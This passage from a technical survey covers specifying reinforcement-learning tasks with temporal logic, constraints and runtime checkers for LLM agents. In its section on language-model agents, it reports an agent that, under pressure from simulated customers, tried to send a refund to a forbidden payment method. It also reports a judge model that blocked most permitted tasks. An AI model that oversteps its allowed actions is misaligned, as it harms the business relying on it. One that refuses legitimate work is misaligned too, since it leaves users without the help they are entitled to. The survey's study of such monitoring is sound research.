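The fast route has the higher return whenever ε is below (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.11 for γ = 0.9. At ε = 0.05, where the agent waits 20 steps on average, the fast route has a return of 4.5 and the slow one about 2.8. Raising γ to 0.99 lowers the threshold to about 0.01, but the same problem occurs if the average wait is long enough that ε falls below the new threshold.

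Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward chosen without knowledge of the transition probabilities gives the right policy in every environment of this kind, even if the reward can depend on the whole trajectory. Suppose a designer has fixed a reward and discount factor. If the fast route always succeeds and the waiting room has no exit, the fast route must have a higher return for the agent to choose correctly. If the waiting room instead has an exit to the goal that opens extremely rarely, and the fast route fails extremely rarely, the slow route becomes the right choice because only it succeeds with certainty. But the agent usually waits so long for the exit to open that discounting makes later rewards negligible. The slow route's return therefore barely changes, the fast route keeps most of its advantage, and the agent still takes the fast route.

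Adding memory to the reward doesn't help here, unlike in the coffee example. Removing the discount would help, because the expected return can then equal the probability of reaching the goal, as in the earlier reach-avoid tasks. But the usual convergence proofs for learning algorithms depend on a discount factor below 1.

Some methods keep discounting but adapt it to the formula. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses two discount factors. As Alur and colleagues describe the method, accepting states give a reward of 1 − γ₁ and are discounted by γ₁, while all other states give no reward and are discounted by a higher factor, γ₂. An agent that stays in accepting states forever then collects a total reward of 1, however large γ₁ is.

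If both factors are close enough to 1, the best policy under this reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. How close they must be depends on the transition probabilities. In the example with two routes, γ₂ must be above 1/(1 + ε), which is about 0.990 for ε = 0.01 and 0.999 for ε = 0.001. The designer therefore has to know how slow the slowest worthwhile route is. A similar method by Hahn and colleagues, which ends the run with a small probability after each accepting state, has the same weakness. Users commonly pick a large default for its parameter and hope it is large enough.

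Voloshin and colleagues (2023) propose another approach, eventual discounting, in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*. Jothimurugan and colleagues say it preserves optimal behaviour, which ordinary discounting at every step cannot do. It still cannot provide a PAC guarantee for the original formula, because the theorem of Yang and colleagues applies to every learning algorithm, whatever reward it uses internally.

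### Deadlines and known probabilities

If the whole run has a deadline of H steps, the formula can be translated exactly into rewards. The designer gives a reward of 1 at step H if the trajectory satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Because every reward comes at step H, discounting scales them all equally and gives no advantage to faster routes. The PAC guarantees for rewards over a fixed number of steps then also apply to the formula.

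The guaranteed number of samples can still be enormous. Yang and colleagues derive a bound that, apart from constants and logarithms, is

|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε,

where |S| is the number of enlarged states and |A| the number of actions. The 5 by 5 grid with four memory states has 100 enlarged states and four actions. With H = 50 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 2.5 trillion sampled steps. An agent would normally learn such a small grid far sooner, so this guarantee is of little use for planning a training run.

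The deadline also changes the task. A robot that satisfies "stay on the path for 100 steps" may leave it on step 101. In the example with two routes, a tight deadline again favours the fast one. If ε = 0.01, the slow route is more likely to succeed only when the agent has at least 70 steps in total. The designer has to know roughly how long good behaviour takes, which is close to what they need to know to choose a discount factor.

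Knowing something about the transition probabilities can restore the guarantee without a deadline. Suppose the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. An action that can slip then has less than a 5% chance of going 299 tries without slipping, so the agent can conclude with reasonable confidence that an action with such a record is safe. If the lower bound is one in a million, the agent needs about 3 million tries. Jothimurugan and colleagues list other kinds of knowledge that suffice, such as which transitions are possible or how quickly the environment settles into its long-run behaviour.

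A designer may know these things for a simulator or a board game. For a robot in a house, any lower bound on the probability of the rarest event is hard to justify, and the guarantee fails if the true probability is lower than the bound. An algorithm by Ashok and colleagues can instead return the best policy it has found when time runs out, with a bound on how far that policy may be from optimal. Yang and colleagues point out that this bound can be 1, in which case it gives no information about the policy.

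### Operators that expire

The designer can let the formula's operators expire at random instead of setting one deadline. Littman and colleagues call this geometric LTL. In their version of G good, the agent has to stay in good states only until the operator expires. At each step in a good state, the check continues with probability m and otherwise ends in success. If it continues, the agent leaves the good state with probability e, which counts as a failure.

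Let V be the probability of satisfying the formula from the good state. The check either ends immediately, or continues with the agent still in the good state, where its chance of success is V again. Therefore

V = (1 − m) + m(1 − e)V,

which gives

V = (1 − m) / (1 − m(1 − e)).

(The formula that Littman and colleagues print differs slightly from this one and does not follow from their description of the process.) With m = 0.9, the check lasts ten steps on average, and V is 1 for e = 0, about 0.917 for e = 0.01 and about 0.526 for e = 0.1. The table compares this with ordinary LTL and a fixed deadline.

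| Probability of leaving at each step (e) | Good forever | Good for 100 steps | Geometric, m = 0.9 | Geometric, m = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.905 | 0.991 | 0.910 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.366 | 0.917 | 0.503 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.526 | 0.092 |

Under ordinary LTL, the score drops from 1 to 0 as soon as e is above zero. Under geometric LTL with m = 0.9, an error of 0.001 in the estimate of e changes the score by at most about 0.009, so the agent can learn e accurately enough from a finite sample. However, an agent certain to leave the good state eventually can still score 0.917. A larger m penalises small slips more heavily but also makes the score more sensitive to errors in the estimate.

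Geometric LTL also still favours speed. In the example with two routes, "eventually reach the goal" favours the fast route whenever ε is below (1 − m)/m, which is the discounting threshold with m in place of γ.

Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study a version without random expiry that scores each trajectory between 0 and 1. "Eventually p" scores λⁿ if p first holds after n steps, and "always p" scores 1 − λⁿ if p first fails after n steps. For the agent in the good state, the geometric formula above gives the average score under "always good", with λ in place of m. When two conditions are joined by "and", the trajectory gets the lower of their scores.

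Discounting can reward breaking a rule. Take the formula "eventually goal and always no obstacle" with λ = 0.99. A robot that hits an obstacle after 60 steps and reaches the goal after 70 gets 0.495 for the goal and 0.453 for avoiding obstacles, and its score is the lower of the two, 0.453. A robot that reaches the goal after 200 steps without hitting an obstacle scores only 0.134. Ordinary LTL would accept the 200-step route and reject the shorter one.

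Discounted LTL can also require more memory. Suppose an agent can leave a region only once, and one part of the formula rewards staying while the other rewards leaving. With λ = 0.99, the best compromise is to leave after 69 steps, so the agent has to count to 69. With λ = 0.9, it leaves after seven. If all the operators share the same discount factor, the required memory is always finite, and a reward machine with ordinary discounted rewards can express the formula. With different factors, the best policy may need infinite memory, and when the paper appeared, nobody had an algorithm for computing it, even in a known environment. A PAC guarantee still exists, because the agent only has to get close to the best score.

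Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, explain what these substitutes have in common. They prove that a score has a PAC guarantee if, for any ε > 0, there is a number of steps after which the rest of the trajectory can change the score by at most ε. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards from step 688 onwards add up to at most 0.1. "Eventually reach the goal" fails this test because two trajectories can agree for any number of steps, yet one can score 0 and the other 1.

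The theorem covers geometric LTL, reward machines with discounted rewards, and the reward of Bozkurt and colleagues. In each case, the guarantee applies to the substitute score, so the agent may learn a policy that does well on that score but poorly on the original formula. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### Average rewards

Discounting fails because it gives early steps more weight. The average reward over an infinite trajectory avoids this because no finite number of steps affects it. For "eventually reach the goal", a reward machine can give a reward of 0 at each step until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step afterwards. The long-run average is then 1 for every successful trajectory and 0 for every other, so its expected value is the probability of satisfying the formula.

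Formulas about recurring events are harder. In 2021, Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine whose only input is the propositions can express G F b, "b keeps recurring forever", through average rewards in every environment. The machine must give a higher average reward when b always holds than when it never does. But if b recurs forever at ever-longer gaps, or at very long regular ones, the average reward is close to what it would be if b never held. An agent might therefore prefer an option where b will probably hold all the time, but might never hold, to one where b is rare but certain to recur. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states could do better.

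Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, prove that a machine can translate a temporal formula into rewards without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. The machine reads the environment's actual states and actions, tracks the formula's automaton, and rewards the agent for settling into a pattern of behaviour that satisfies the formula forever.

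They also show that the reward needs memory. In their example, a car can wait at home or drive to a petrol station and back, and it should visit the station exactly once. After the visit, it waits at home forever, so its average reward is the reward for waiting. A car that never goes to the station has the same average, so no Markov reward can make only the right behaviour optimal. A machine with three memory states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is one.

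Le and colleagues' algorithm learns from average rewards by solving a series of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1, so the series eventually passes whatever discount factor the environment requires. They prove that, for any LTL formula, the learned policies' probability of satisfying it approaches the best possible, which settled another question that Alur and colleagues had left open. This guarantee holds only in the limit, with no bound on the time needed. The designer also needs a new machine for each set of states, whereas a machine that reads only propositions could be reused.

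### Learning without knowing when to stop

Two results from 2026 improve on this kind of guarantee for the task "reach the goal". This task is central because other LTL formulas reduce to it. To reduce a formula, an algorithm first finds the enlarged states from which the agent can satisfy it with certainty, then maximises the probability of reaching those states.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) build on the fact that a lower bound on the transition probabilities is enough for a PAC guarantee. Their agent doesn't know such a bound, so it guesses one. In stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ. It then gathers enough samples that, if the guess is right, it gets within 1/2ᵏ of the best policy with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ.

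The guesses eventually become small enough to be correct. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many of the later stages fail. Only finitely many policies fix one action per state, so there is a gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once the permitted error is smaller than this gap, any of these policies within that error must be optimal. With probability 1, the agent therefore produces only optimal policies after some finite stage. Le and colleagues had proved only that the policies get ever closer to optimal.

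The agent cannot tell when it has reached this stage, because the stage depends on the smallest transition probability and the gap, and the agent knows neither. Even for an environment with two states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, the proved lower bound on the gap is only about 2.4 × 10⁻¹², and the permitted error does not get that small until stage 39.

The agent did much better in practice. Palasamudram and colleagues tested a modified version on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each. In the median case, the policies reached their final quality at stage 2. On one benchmark, however, the agent's upper and lower bounds on the satisfaction probability only began to converge around stage 16, so it had found an optimal policy long before it could show that the policy was good.

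An earlier method has to estimate a probability for every combination of state, action and next state. Chang and Bansal (2026) avoid this in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* with an algorithm that stores only a value and a counter for each state and action. With 1,000 states and four actions, that means 8,000 numbers, compared with up to 4 million transition estimates. The algorithm is ordinary Q-learning without discounting. It repeatedly adjusts its estimate of each action's value, while keeping the value of the goal fixed at 1 and that of every dead end at 0. A version that replays each run backwards found the best value on every benchmark tested, with far fewer samples than the earlier method.

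Without a discount factor, the standard convergence proof doesn't work. Chang and Bansal replace the discount factor with the expected number of steps until the run ends, which the agent doesn't need to know. This works only if the agent cannot postpone the end forever. If a robot can wait without penalty, waiting has the same value as the best action available afterwards, so a policy of always waiting can look optimal.

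Chang and Bansal note that merging each region where the agent can stay forever into a single state removes this problem. But to identify those regions, the agent must first know which transitions are possible. In the task "stay in good states forever", the good state is such a region if one action never slips. Before merging it, the agent would have to establish that the action's slip probability is exactly zero, which it cannot do from a finite sample.

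## Experiments with penalty weights and separate constraints

The learning algorithms in the previous section train an agent to satisfy a single formula. Designers more often have a task and several rules, and they usually subtract a penalty from the task's reward whenever the agent breaks a rule. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured how hard it is to find penalties that work, using tasks modelled on those of computer-controlled characters in video games.

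### Searching for penalty weights

The agent has to reach a green tile in a small arena. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the tile, which ends the run, and small shaping rewards for getting closer. It also has to look at a marker at least 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and keep its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. The full reward at each step is

task reward − w₁ × (not looking) − w₂ × (in lava) − w₃ × (low energy),

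where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds at that step and 0 otherwise.

Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the task reward. They trained one agent per combination for 3 million steps and then tested it on 1,000 runs.

| Rules | Agents trained | Agents that obeyed the rules and did well on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many, with weights from 0.1 to 2 |
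| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

For three rules, "doing well" meant a success rate near 1. The researchers gave no cut-off for two rules, so the count of two successful agents depends on their judgement. One of these agents had weights of 0.1 and 2, and the other had 0.25 and 1.

With only one agent per combination, those two might not succeed again, and some of the other 47 might have been unlucky. Luck is a less likely explanation for the result with three rules. If the agents had an average success chance of even 1%, all 343 would fail only about 3% of the time. But neighbouring weights on the grid differ by a factor of about two, so good combinations could lie between them, and some agents might have succeeded with more training. The experiment shows that a coarse search can become useless very quickly as rules are added, but it covers only one arena,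 so it doesn't show how quickly this happens in other tasks, such as setting collision penalties for driving agents.

The difficulty in Roy and colleagues' experiments was balancing the weights. The experiments do not show that the rewards lacked memory. The agent can tell from its current observations whether it is in lava, low on energy or facing the marker, so a Markov reward can score all three rules one step at a time. Roy and colleagues also gave the agent a running record of how often each event had occurred in the current run.

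A finer search over penalty weights would not always help, because a cap generally does not reduce to a single reward. The best policy under a cap may have to choose between two routes at random, and no fixed weight makes that random choice better than both routes.

### Weights that change during training

Roy and colleagues propose specifying the limits and letting the training algorithm find the weights. They use a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises its task reward while keeping the expected total of each separate cost below a limit. Each cost is 1 on steps where a particular event occurs and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the share of steps on which the event occurs. The designer can therefore express the lava rule as a limit of 0.01. Sensible limits are harder to choose for other kinds of cost, and Roy and colleagues mention earlier work that first had to train an unconstrained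 agent to find them.

Swapping the 0s and 1s in a yes-or-no cost is also an easy way to require an event instead of forbidding it. But replacing a penalty with a bonus in an ordinary reward can change when the agent chooses to end the run, as in the earlier examples of hovering near the goal and crashing early to save fuel.

The algorithm gives each cost Cₖ a weight λₖ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and trains the agent on the reward

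R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂ − … .

From time to time it also updates each multiplier:

λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η × (measured share of steps − limit)),

where η sets the size of the update. If the agent spends 6% of its steps in lava and the limit is 1%, the multiplier rises by 0.05η. If the share then drops to 0.5%, the multiplier falls by 0.005η, and the agent can pay more attention to the task again. In the arena, Roy and colleagues measured these shares over the latest 2,000 steps, so a 1% limit allowed 20 steps in lava.

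If the agent takes a long time to learn to obey a rule, that rule's multiplier keeps growing and can destabilise training. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by forbidding an agent to touch the ground, which was impossible, for 7.5 million steps and then replacing this rule with a feasible one. With ordinary multipliers, the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed. To prevent this, they compute the multipliers from underlying parameters zₖ:

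λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The task reward gets the remaining weight, λ₀, so all the weights add up to 1. Training with these normalised multipliers stayed stable in the same test.

However, normalising can leave almost no weight for the task. With five rules, if one rule's z rises to 5 while a₀ and the other z values are 0, that rule gets a weight of about 0.97 and the task gets less than 0.01. Roy and colleagues therefore add success as another constraint, such as "reach the goal in 99% of runs". In the best version of their method, the task reward is multiplied by the larger of λ₀ and the success constraint's multiplier. The agent then still gets the small rewards for approaching the goal while it learns to obey the rules.

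They tested the method in the arena with five rules, adding a speed limit and a limit on jumping to the original three. They trained five agents per setting for 10 million steps each:

| Training method | Rules | Task |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | Broke all five | Learned quickly |
| Five constraints | Obeyed | Failed completely |
| Five constraints and a success constraint | Obeyed | Succeeded |
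| The same, with the success multiplier also applied to the task reward | Obeyed | Succeeded, and learned much faster |

The method also worked with four rules in a much larger world with buildings, mountains and jump pads, although training took up to 50 million steps.

These results are encouraging but are not a direct comparison with the grid search. Roy and colleagues did not run their method on the three-rule task for 3 million steps, or train agents with fixed penalties for 10 million. Some of the advantage may therefore come from longer training. Even so, a single run of 10 million steps uses far fewer steps than the grid's 343 runs, which took about a billion in total.

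*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) recommends constraints as the default way to specify rewards. Roy concedes that some behaviour is hard to express as a yes-or-no cost and that adjusting the multipliers lengthens training. In his experience, having to redesign the reward less often more than makes up for both drawbacks.

### What a limit on frequency leaves out

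The average share of steps that break a rule is a poor measure of how many runs obey it throughout. Suppose every run lasts 200 steps. An agent that spends two steps in lava on every run meets a 1% limit, although every run breaks the rule "never enter lava". An agent that spends one run in 100 entirely in lava and avoids it in the other 99 has the same average. The satisfaction probability of G ¬lava is 0 for the first agent and 0.99 for the second.

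Setting the limit to zero would express "never", but the basic multiplier could then never fall, because the measured share cannot go below zero. If every route carries some risk, no policy meets the limit.

Limits on frequency also ignore order. An agent that visits the coffee machine and then the office makes the same number of visits to each as an agent that visits them in reverse, so both agents satisfy or violate any limit on the two visit rates together. Temporal logic can express order but is less suited to frequency. The survey *SoK* (2026) points out that past-looking LTL has no operator for computing a rate over a moving window of steps. The designer has to build the counting into the propositions or the automaton, or use a richer logic.

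To limit how often an agent breaks a rule about the order of events, a designer can keep the constrained MDP and compute the cost from an automaton. For example, the cost could be 1 the first time the agent enters the office without having visited the coffee machine, and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, the expected total cost is the probability of breaking the rule during a run, and the designer can use the multiplier method to try to keep it below 1%.

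### Constraints computed by an automaton

Quint, Xu and colleagues developed this approach in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019). The designer writes a pattern of forbidden behaviour, and software turns it into an automaton whose memory state determines the cost at each step. As with a reward machine, the agent also receives the memory state as an input.

One rule forbids "dithering", which in one dimension means moving left, right, left, right or the reverse. If the agent has just moved left, right and left, moving right breaks the rule. Whether a move to the right is allowed therefore depends on the last three moves. Another rule, against "overactuation", forbids four moves in a row in the same direction.

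An agent that pays a cost only when it completes a forbidden pattern gets no warning beforehand. Quint and colleagues add warnings with the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues. The potential of a memory state q is

Φ(q) = (1/2)^(T(q)/T₀),

where T(q) is the average number of steps from q to the next violation and T₀ is a baseline. The potential is close to 1 when a violation is imminent, 0.5 when it is T₀ steps away and 0.125 when it is three times as far away. The agent pays extra as it gets closer to a violation and gets a refund if it backs away.

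Quint and colleagues tested the method with Lagrange multipliers on 12 tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. Agents that received the automaton's state as an input accumulated less cost during training in 11 tasks than agents trained with the same algorithm without it. At the end of training, the agents with this input had fewer violations in nine tasks and higher returns in seven. Quint and colleagues report that their method was at least as good on both cost and return in six tasks. That count holds if cost is the total accumulated during training, but it drops to four if cost is measured by violations at the end of training.

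These experiments do not test memory, because the rule was only to avoid touching hazards. The robot's sensors already measured the distance to the nearest hazard, and the automaton's state recorded that distance in ten levels. The improvement must therefore come from presenting the information in a more convenient form.

The dithering and overactuation rules do need memory. Quint and colleagues tested them in Atari games, using fixed penalties instead of multipliers. They also tried blocking, in which the software checks before each move whether it would complete a forbidden pattern and, if so, substitutes the agent's next-best move. Blocking during play guarantees zero violations of these rules because an allowed move always exists. The table shows violations per 100 steps for agents that played without blocking.

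| Game and rule | No constraint | Penalty, with memory state as input | Blocking during training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, overactuation | 13.59 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Seaquest, overactuation | 9.74 | 2.71 | 8.30 |
| Space Invaders, overactuation | 10.88 | 5.39 | 14.62 |
| Breakout, dithering | 0.12 | 0.0008 | 0.007 |
| Seaquest, dithering | 1.61 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Space Invaders, dithering | 0.53 | 0 | 0.008 |

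In Space Invaders, once the blocking stopped, agents trained with it broke the overactuation rule more often than unconstrained agents. A blocked agent never experiences the consequences of breaking the rule, so it may not learn to follow it. The comparison between the last two columns is rough because Quint and colleagues chose the penalty settings to minimise violations and the blocking settings to maximise the game score.

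The table also cannot show how much the memory state helped, because the unconstrained agents had neither a penalty nor a memory state. Separating the two effects would require an agent with only the penalty.

Choosing the penalty weight was still difficult. For a simulated running robot, the middle one of five weights raised the average score from about 1,560 to 2,520 and reduced dithering violations from 83 per run to 62. The largest weight reduced violations to 17 but lowered the score to about 640.

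### Restraining bolts

An agent may also have to obey rules about things it cannot observe. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot knows where the items and guests are, but not how old the guests are or what they have already had. Its owner wants every guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol.

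They solve this with a "restraining bolt", named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The bolt has its own sensors and tracks the rules with automata built from temporal formulas. It sends the robot only the automata's memory states and extra rewards for satisfying the formulas. The robot then learns from its own state paired with these memory states.

De Giacomo and colleagues state a theorem that the robot can learn an optimal policy this way, without access to the bolt's sensor readings. But their proof assumes that once the robot's state, the memory states and the action are known, the bolt's current readings do not help to predict what happens next, which isn't always true. In their party experiment, two people sat in fixed places, so the robot could learn by trial what to serve at each seat. If the guests changed seats every evening, the robot would need to know where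 the minor was sitting before it served anyone, and it could not get this from a memory state that records only past servings.

In the experiments, agents playing Breakout learned to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. On a 5 by 7 grid, a robot learned to visit three cells of each of seven colours, one colour at a time in a fixed order. In the party simulation, the robot learned to obey the rules after about a minute of training. De Giacomo and colleagues chose the time limits so that training would always find a policy that obeyed the rules, so the results show that agents can learn such rules with a bolt, but not how often they fail to.

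A restraining bolt adds its rewards to the agent's own rather than blocking actions, so a large enough task reward can make breaking the rules worthwhile. The designer has to scale the bolt's rewards appropriately, a problem De Giacomo and colleagues leave out of their paper. They also state that they do not guarantee obedience, even after training.

### Checking language-model agents as they act

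Language-model agents act by calling software tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. Many of their rules govern the sequence of actions, such as "verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund". Several recent systems enforce such rules by checking each call before the tool runs. Like Quint and colleagues' blocking, these checks need no penalty weight.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write "issue a refund only after a policy check" as

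(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund.

The second half allows runs with no refund and no check, which "until" alone would forbid. Their software tracks each formula as an automaton would. It blocks a call that would break a rule and returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can run the check and try again.

The experiments used customer-service tasks in seven areas, such as banking and healthcare, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The rules permitted some tasks and forbade others.

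| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Temporal rules checked by software | 90% | 98% |

Written instructions and the second model prevented most forbidden tasks but also stopped many permitted ones. With a weaker Gemini model, written instructions prevented only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the software still prevented 98%. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software they built on.

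In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar checker on agents serving simulated shop and airline customers. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93% of ordinary shop tasks and 70% of airline tasks. When simulated customers tried to get it to break the rules, it carried out the harmful request in 29% of 17 shop tasks. In one case, it tried to send a refund to a different payment method, which its instructions forbade. With the checker, it followed the rules in every task, as expected when the checker enforces the same rules that the test measures. A more informative result is that it completed 80% of ordinary shop tasks without breaking a rule, up from 77%. The checker also increased the average time for an ordinary task with the open model Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

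Xiao and colleagues applied their rules to 5,435 recorded runs that had broken some procedure, and their checker caught about 75% of them. They attribute the misses mainly to gaps in the rules, because correcting the checker's most important input barely changed the result.

Some procedural rules can be checked without a record of earlier turns. Xiao and colleagues also examined recorded runs by Claude 3.7, which completed 25% to 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the area. When runs that broke a rule were counted as failures, it completed none of the tasks on all four attempts. Most of these failures came from breaking a single rule against sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which software can check from that turn alone. With that rule excluded, the figures were 19% to 59%. Similarly, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026)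 found that five of the obligations it studied depended only on the current call in the recorded data.

Studies differ on how often agents make calls in the wrong order. In *AgentLTL* (2026), all seven models did worst on rules about the order of calls. In *MANTRA* (2026), only 2% of failures were calls in the wrong order, while 76% involved calls the agent never made. Some of the difference may come from different ways of counting failures, since *MANTRA* has a separate category for ordering rules that refer to a missing call.

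Blocking works much better against forbidden calls than against missing ones. If an agent skips an identity check, the software can block the refund until the agent does the check. But if the agent has to send a confirmation after the refund, there may be no later call that depends on it, and the agent could still send it until the session ends. Xiao and colleagues' software therefore reminds the agent of unfinished duties at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent ignores the reminder. In *AgentLTL*, blocking a call with a warning improved compliance for five of the seven models, while ending the run gave the worst compliance for four of them, because the agent had no chance to correct its mistake.

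## Experiments that train agents from temporal formulas

An agent that gets a reward of 1 for satisfying a formula and 0 otherwise may have to explore for a long time before it learns anything. In the earlier 5 by 5 grid, where the shortest successful routes take 11 moves, an agent moving at random has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of completing the task in its first 11 moves. Longer runs have better odds, but until one succeeds, every policy earns 0 and the agent can't tell which policies came close.

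Most of the experiments below therefore give credit for partial success. Some of them measure how far a trajectory is from satisfying the formula, and others reward the agent for advancing through an automaton.

### Scoring how close a trajectory came

A graded score replaces each proposition with a number that is positive when the proposition holds and negative when it doesn't. For example, "within 1 metre of the goal" becomes 1 minus the distance to the goal, and "clear of the obstacle" becomes the distance to the obstacle, which is negative inside it. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest score over the trajectory and "eventually" takes the highest.

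Here is a four-step path scored on F goal ∧ G clear:

| Step | Distance to goal (m) | Score for "goal" | Score for "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Whole path | | 0.5 (highest) | 0.4 (lowest) |

The path scores 0.4, the lower of 0.5 and 0.4, so it satisfies the formula. If the robot had stopped after step 3, the score would have been −0.5, and after step 2 it would have been −2. A 0-or-1 reward would be 0 in both cases, while the graded score is higher for stopping after step 3, which came closer to satisfying the formula.

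Taking the minimum also means that the agent gets no credit for improving anything except the worst part. Suppose the robot must visit a charger as well, and never gets within 6 metres of it. That part scores −5, so the whole path scores −5 whether or not the robot reaches the goal, and even if it drives half a metre into the obstacle.

Maximising the average graded score can also select a policy that breaks the rule more often. Suppose one policy always satisfies the rule with a score of 0.1, while another scores 1 in 90% of runs and breaks the rule with a score of −1 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average score, 0.8, but is less likely to satisfy the rule.

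### Truncated LTL

Li, Vasile and Belta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, trained robots on graded scores. Their language, truncated LTL, applies to finite trajectories and, unlike signal temporal logic, doesn't require a time limit for every operator. In their example, a robot has to put a beer in the fridge. If the designer allows less time for opening the door than the robot's hardware needs, the robot may never find a policy that satisfies the formula, even though it could do the job more slowly.

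The first experiments used a simulated three-jointed arm moving in a plane. In one task, the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the other, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order while avoiding three obstacles. The experiments compared the graded score with two hand-written rewards. One assigned fixed values to reaching goals and hitting obstacles, and the other depended on distances, with weights chosen by a grid search. In the second task, the hand-written rewards also used a record of which goals the arm had visited.

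On the first task, the tuned distance reward did about as well as the graded score. On the second, the graded score did much better, and the reward with fixed amounts didn't produce a useful policy. However, Li and colleagues judged every agent by the truncated LTL score, which favours agents trained to maximise it.

Their test on a physical robot is more convincing because they counted successes. A Baxter robot had to put a piece of bread in a toaster without hitting the toaster or the table, keep its gripper closed until it reached the slot, and then open it. Training took 800 attempts of about six seconds each. The robot trained on the formula then succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained on a hand-written reward never learned when to open its gripper. The researchers tuned that reward's three weights by hand because an exhaustive search on a real robot was infeasible, so better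 weights may exist.

The gripper's position ran from 0 to 100, so an error of 30 units would have outweighed any error in the arm's position when the software took the minimum score. Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper scores in the formula by hand to prevent this. They regard using the minimum as an advantage overall, because it directs learning at the part of the task with the lowest current score.

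These agents had no automaton to track their progress, but their controllers had separate parameters for each time step. An arm could therefore move towards one goal early in the run and another later, using the time step as a kind of memory.

### SPECTRL

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, combined graded scores with an automaton. Their tool, SPECTRL, has a small language with four constructions:

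- achieve b: reach a state where b holds
- φ ensuring b: do φ, with b holding throughout
- φ₁; φ₂: do φ₁ and then φ₂
- φ₁ or φ₂: do either one

A designer can write the task "visit q, then p, while avoiding O and not running out of fuel" as

achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0).

SPECTRL compiles this into a task monitor, an automaton with registers that store real numbers. The memory state records which places the robot has visited. Four registers record how closely it reached q, how closely it reached p, and its shortest distance to O and lowest fuel level so far. A robot that completes the task receives the lowest of these four numbers as its reward.

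The agent chooses when to count q as visited. Any point within a distance of 1 is close enough, but if the agent counts the visit at a distance of 0.9, a register stores 0.1 and the final reward can't exceed that. Moving closer first would raise this limit but take more time.

By itself, this reward would still give every unfinished trajectory a score of minus infinity. SPECTRL replaces that with a finite score that depends on the last stage the robot reached and how close it came to the next one. Suppose a task has three unfinished stages, closeness ranges from −20 to 20, and every finished trajectory scores above −20. An unfinished trajectory then scores between −160 and −120 if it ends in the first stage, between −120 and −80 if it ends in the second, and between −80 and −40 if it ends in the third. Reaching a later stage therefore never lowers the score, however badly the robot does there.

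This shaping preserves the ranking of finished trajectories, so in a deterministic environment it doesn't change which policy is best. Unlike the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, it doesn't guarantee this when outcomes are random. Jothimurugan and colleagues still found that it worked well in a simulation with some randomness.

In that simulation, a robot moved around a plane with one square obstacle and had 40 steps to complete each task. The seven tasks ranged from reaching one place to visiting five in order. The researchers compared SPECTRL with the truncated LTL score, a method for learning under separate constraints, and a version of SPECTRL that gave no credit for unfinished stages. They trained each agent five times.

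SPECTRL's success rate was close to 100% in every run on five of the tasks, and in four of the five runs on the two longest. Jothimurugan and colleagues report at least 97% on every task, but that figure can't include the runs that fell short. Their plots leave out the best and worst run in each set of five. Without credit for unfinished stages, agents could start learning only after finishing a task by chance, which was especially a problem on the longer sequences.

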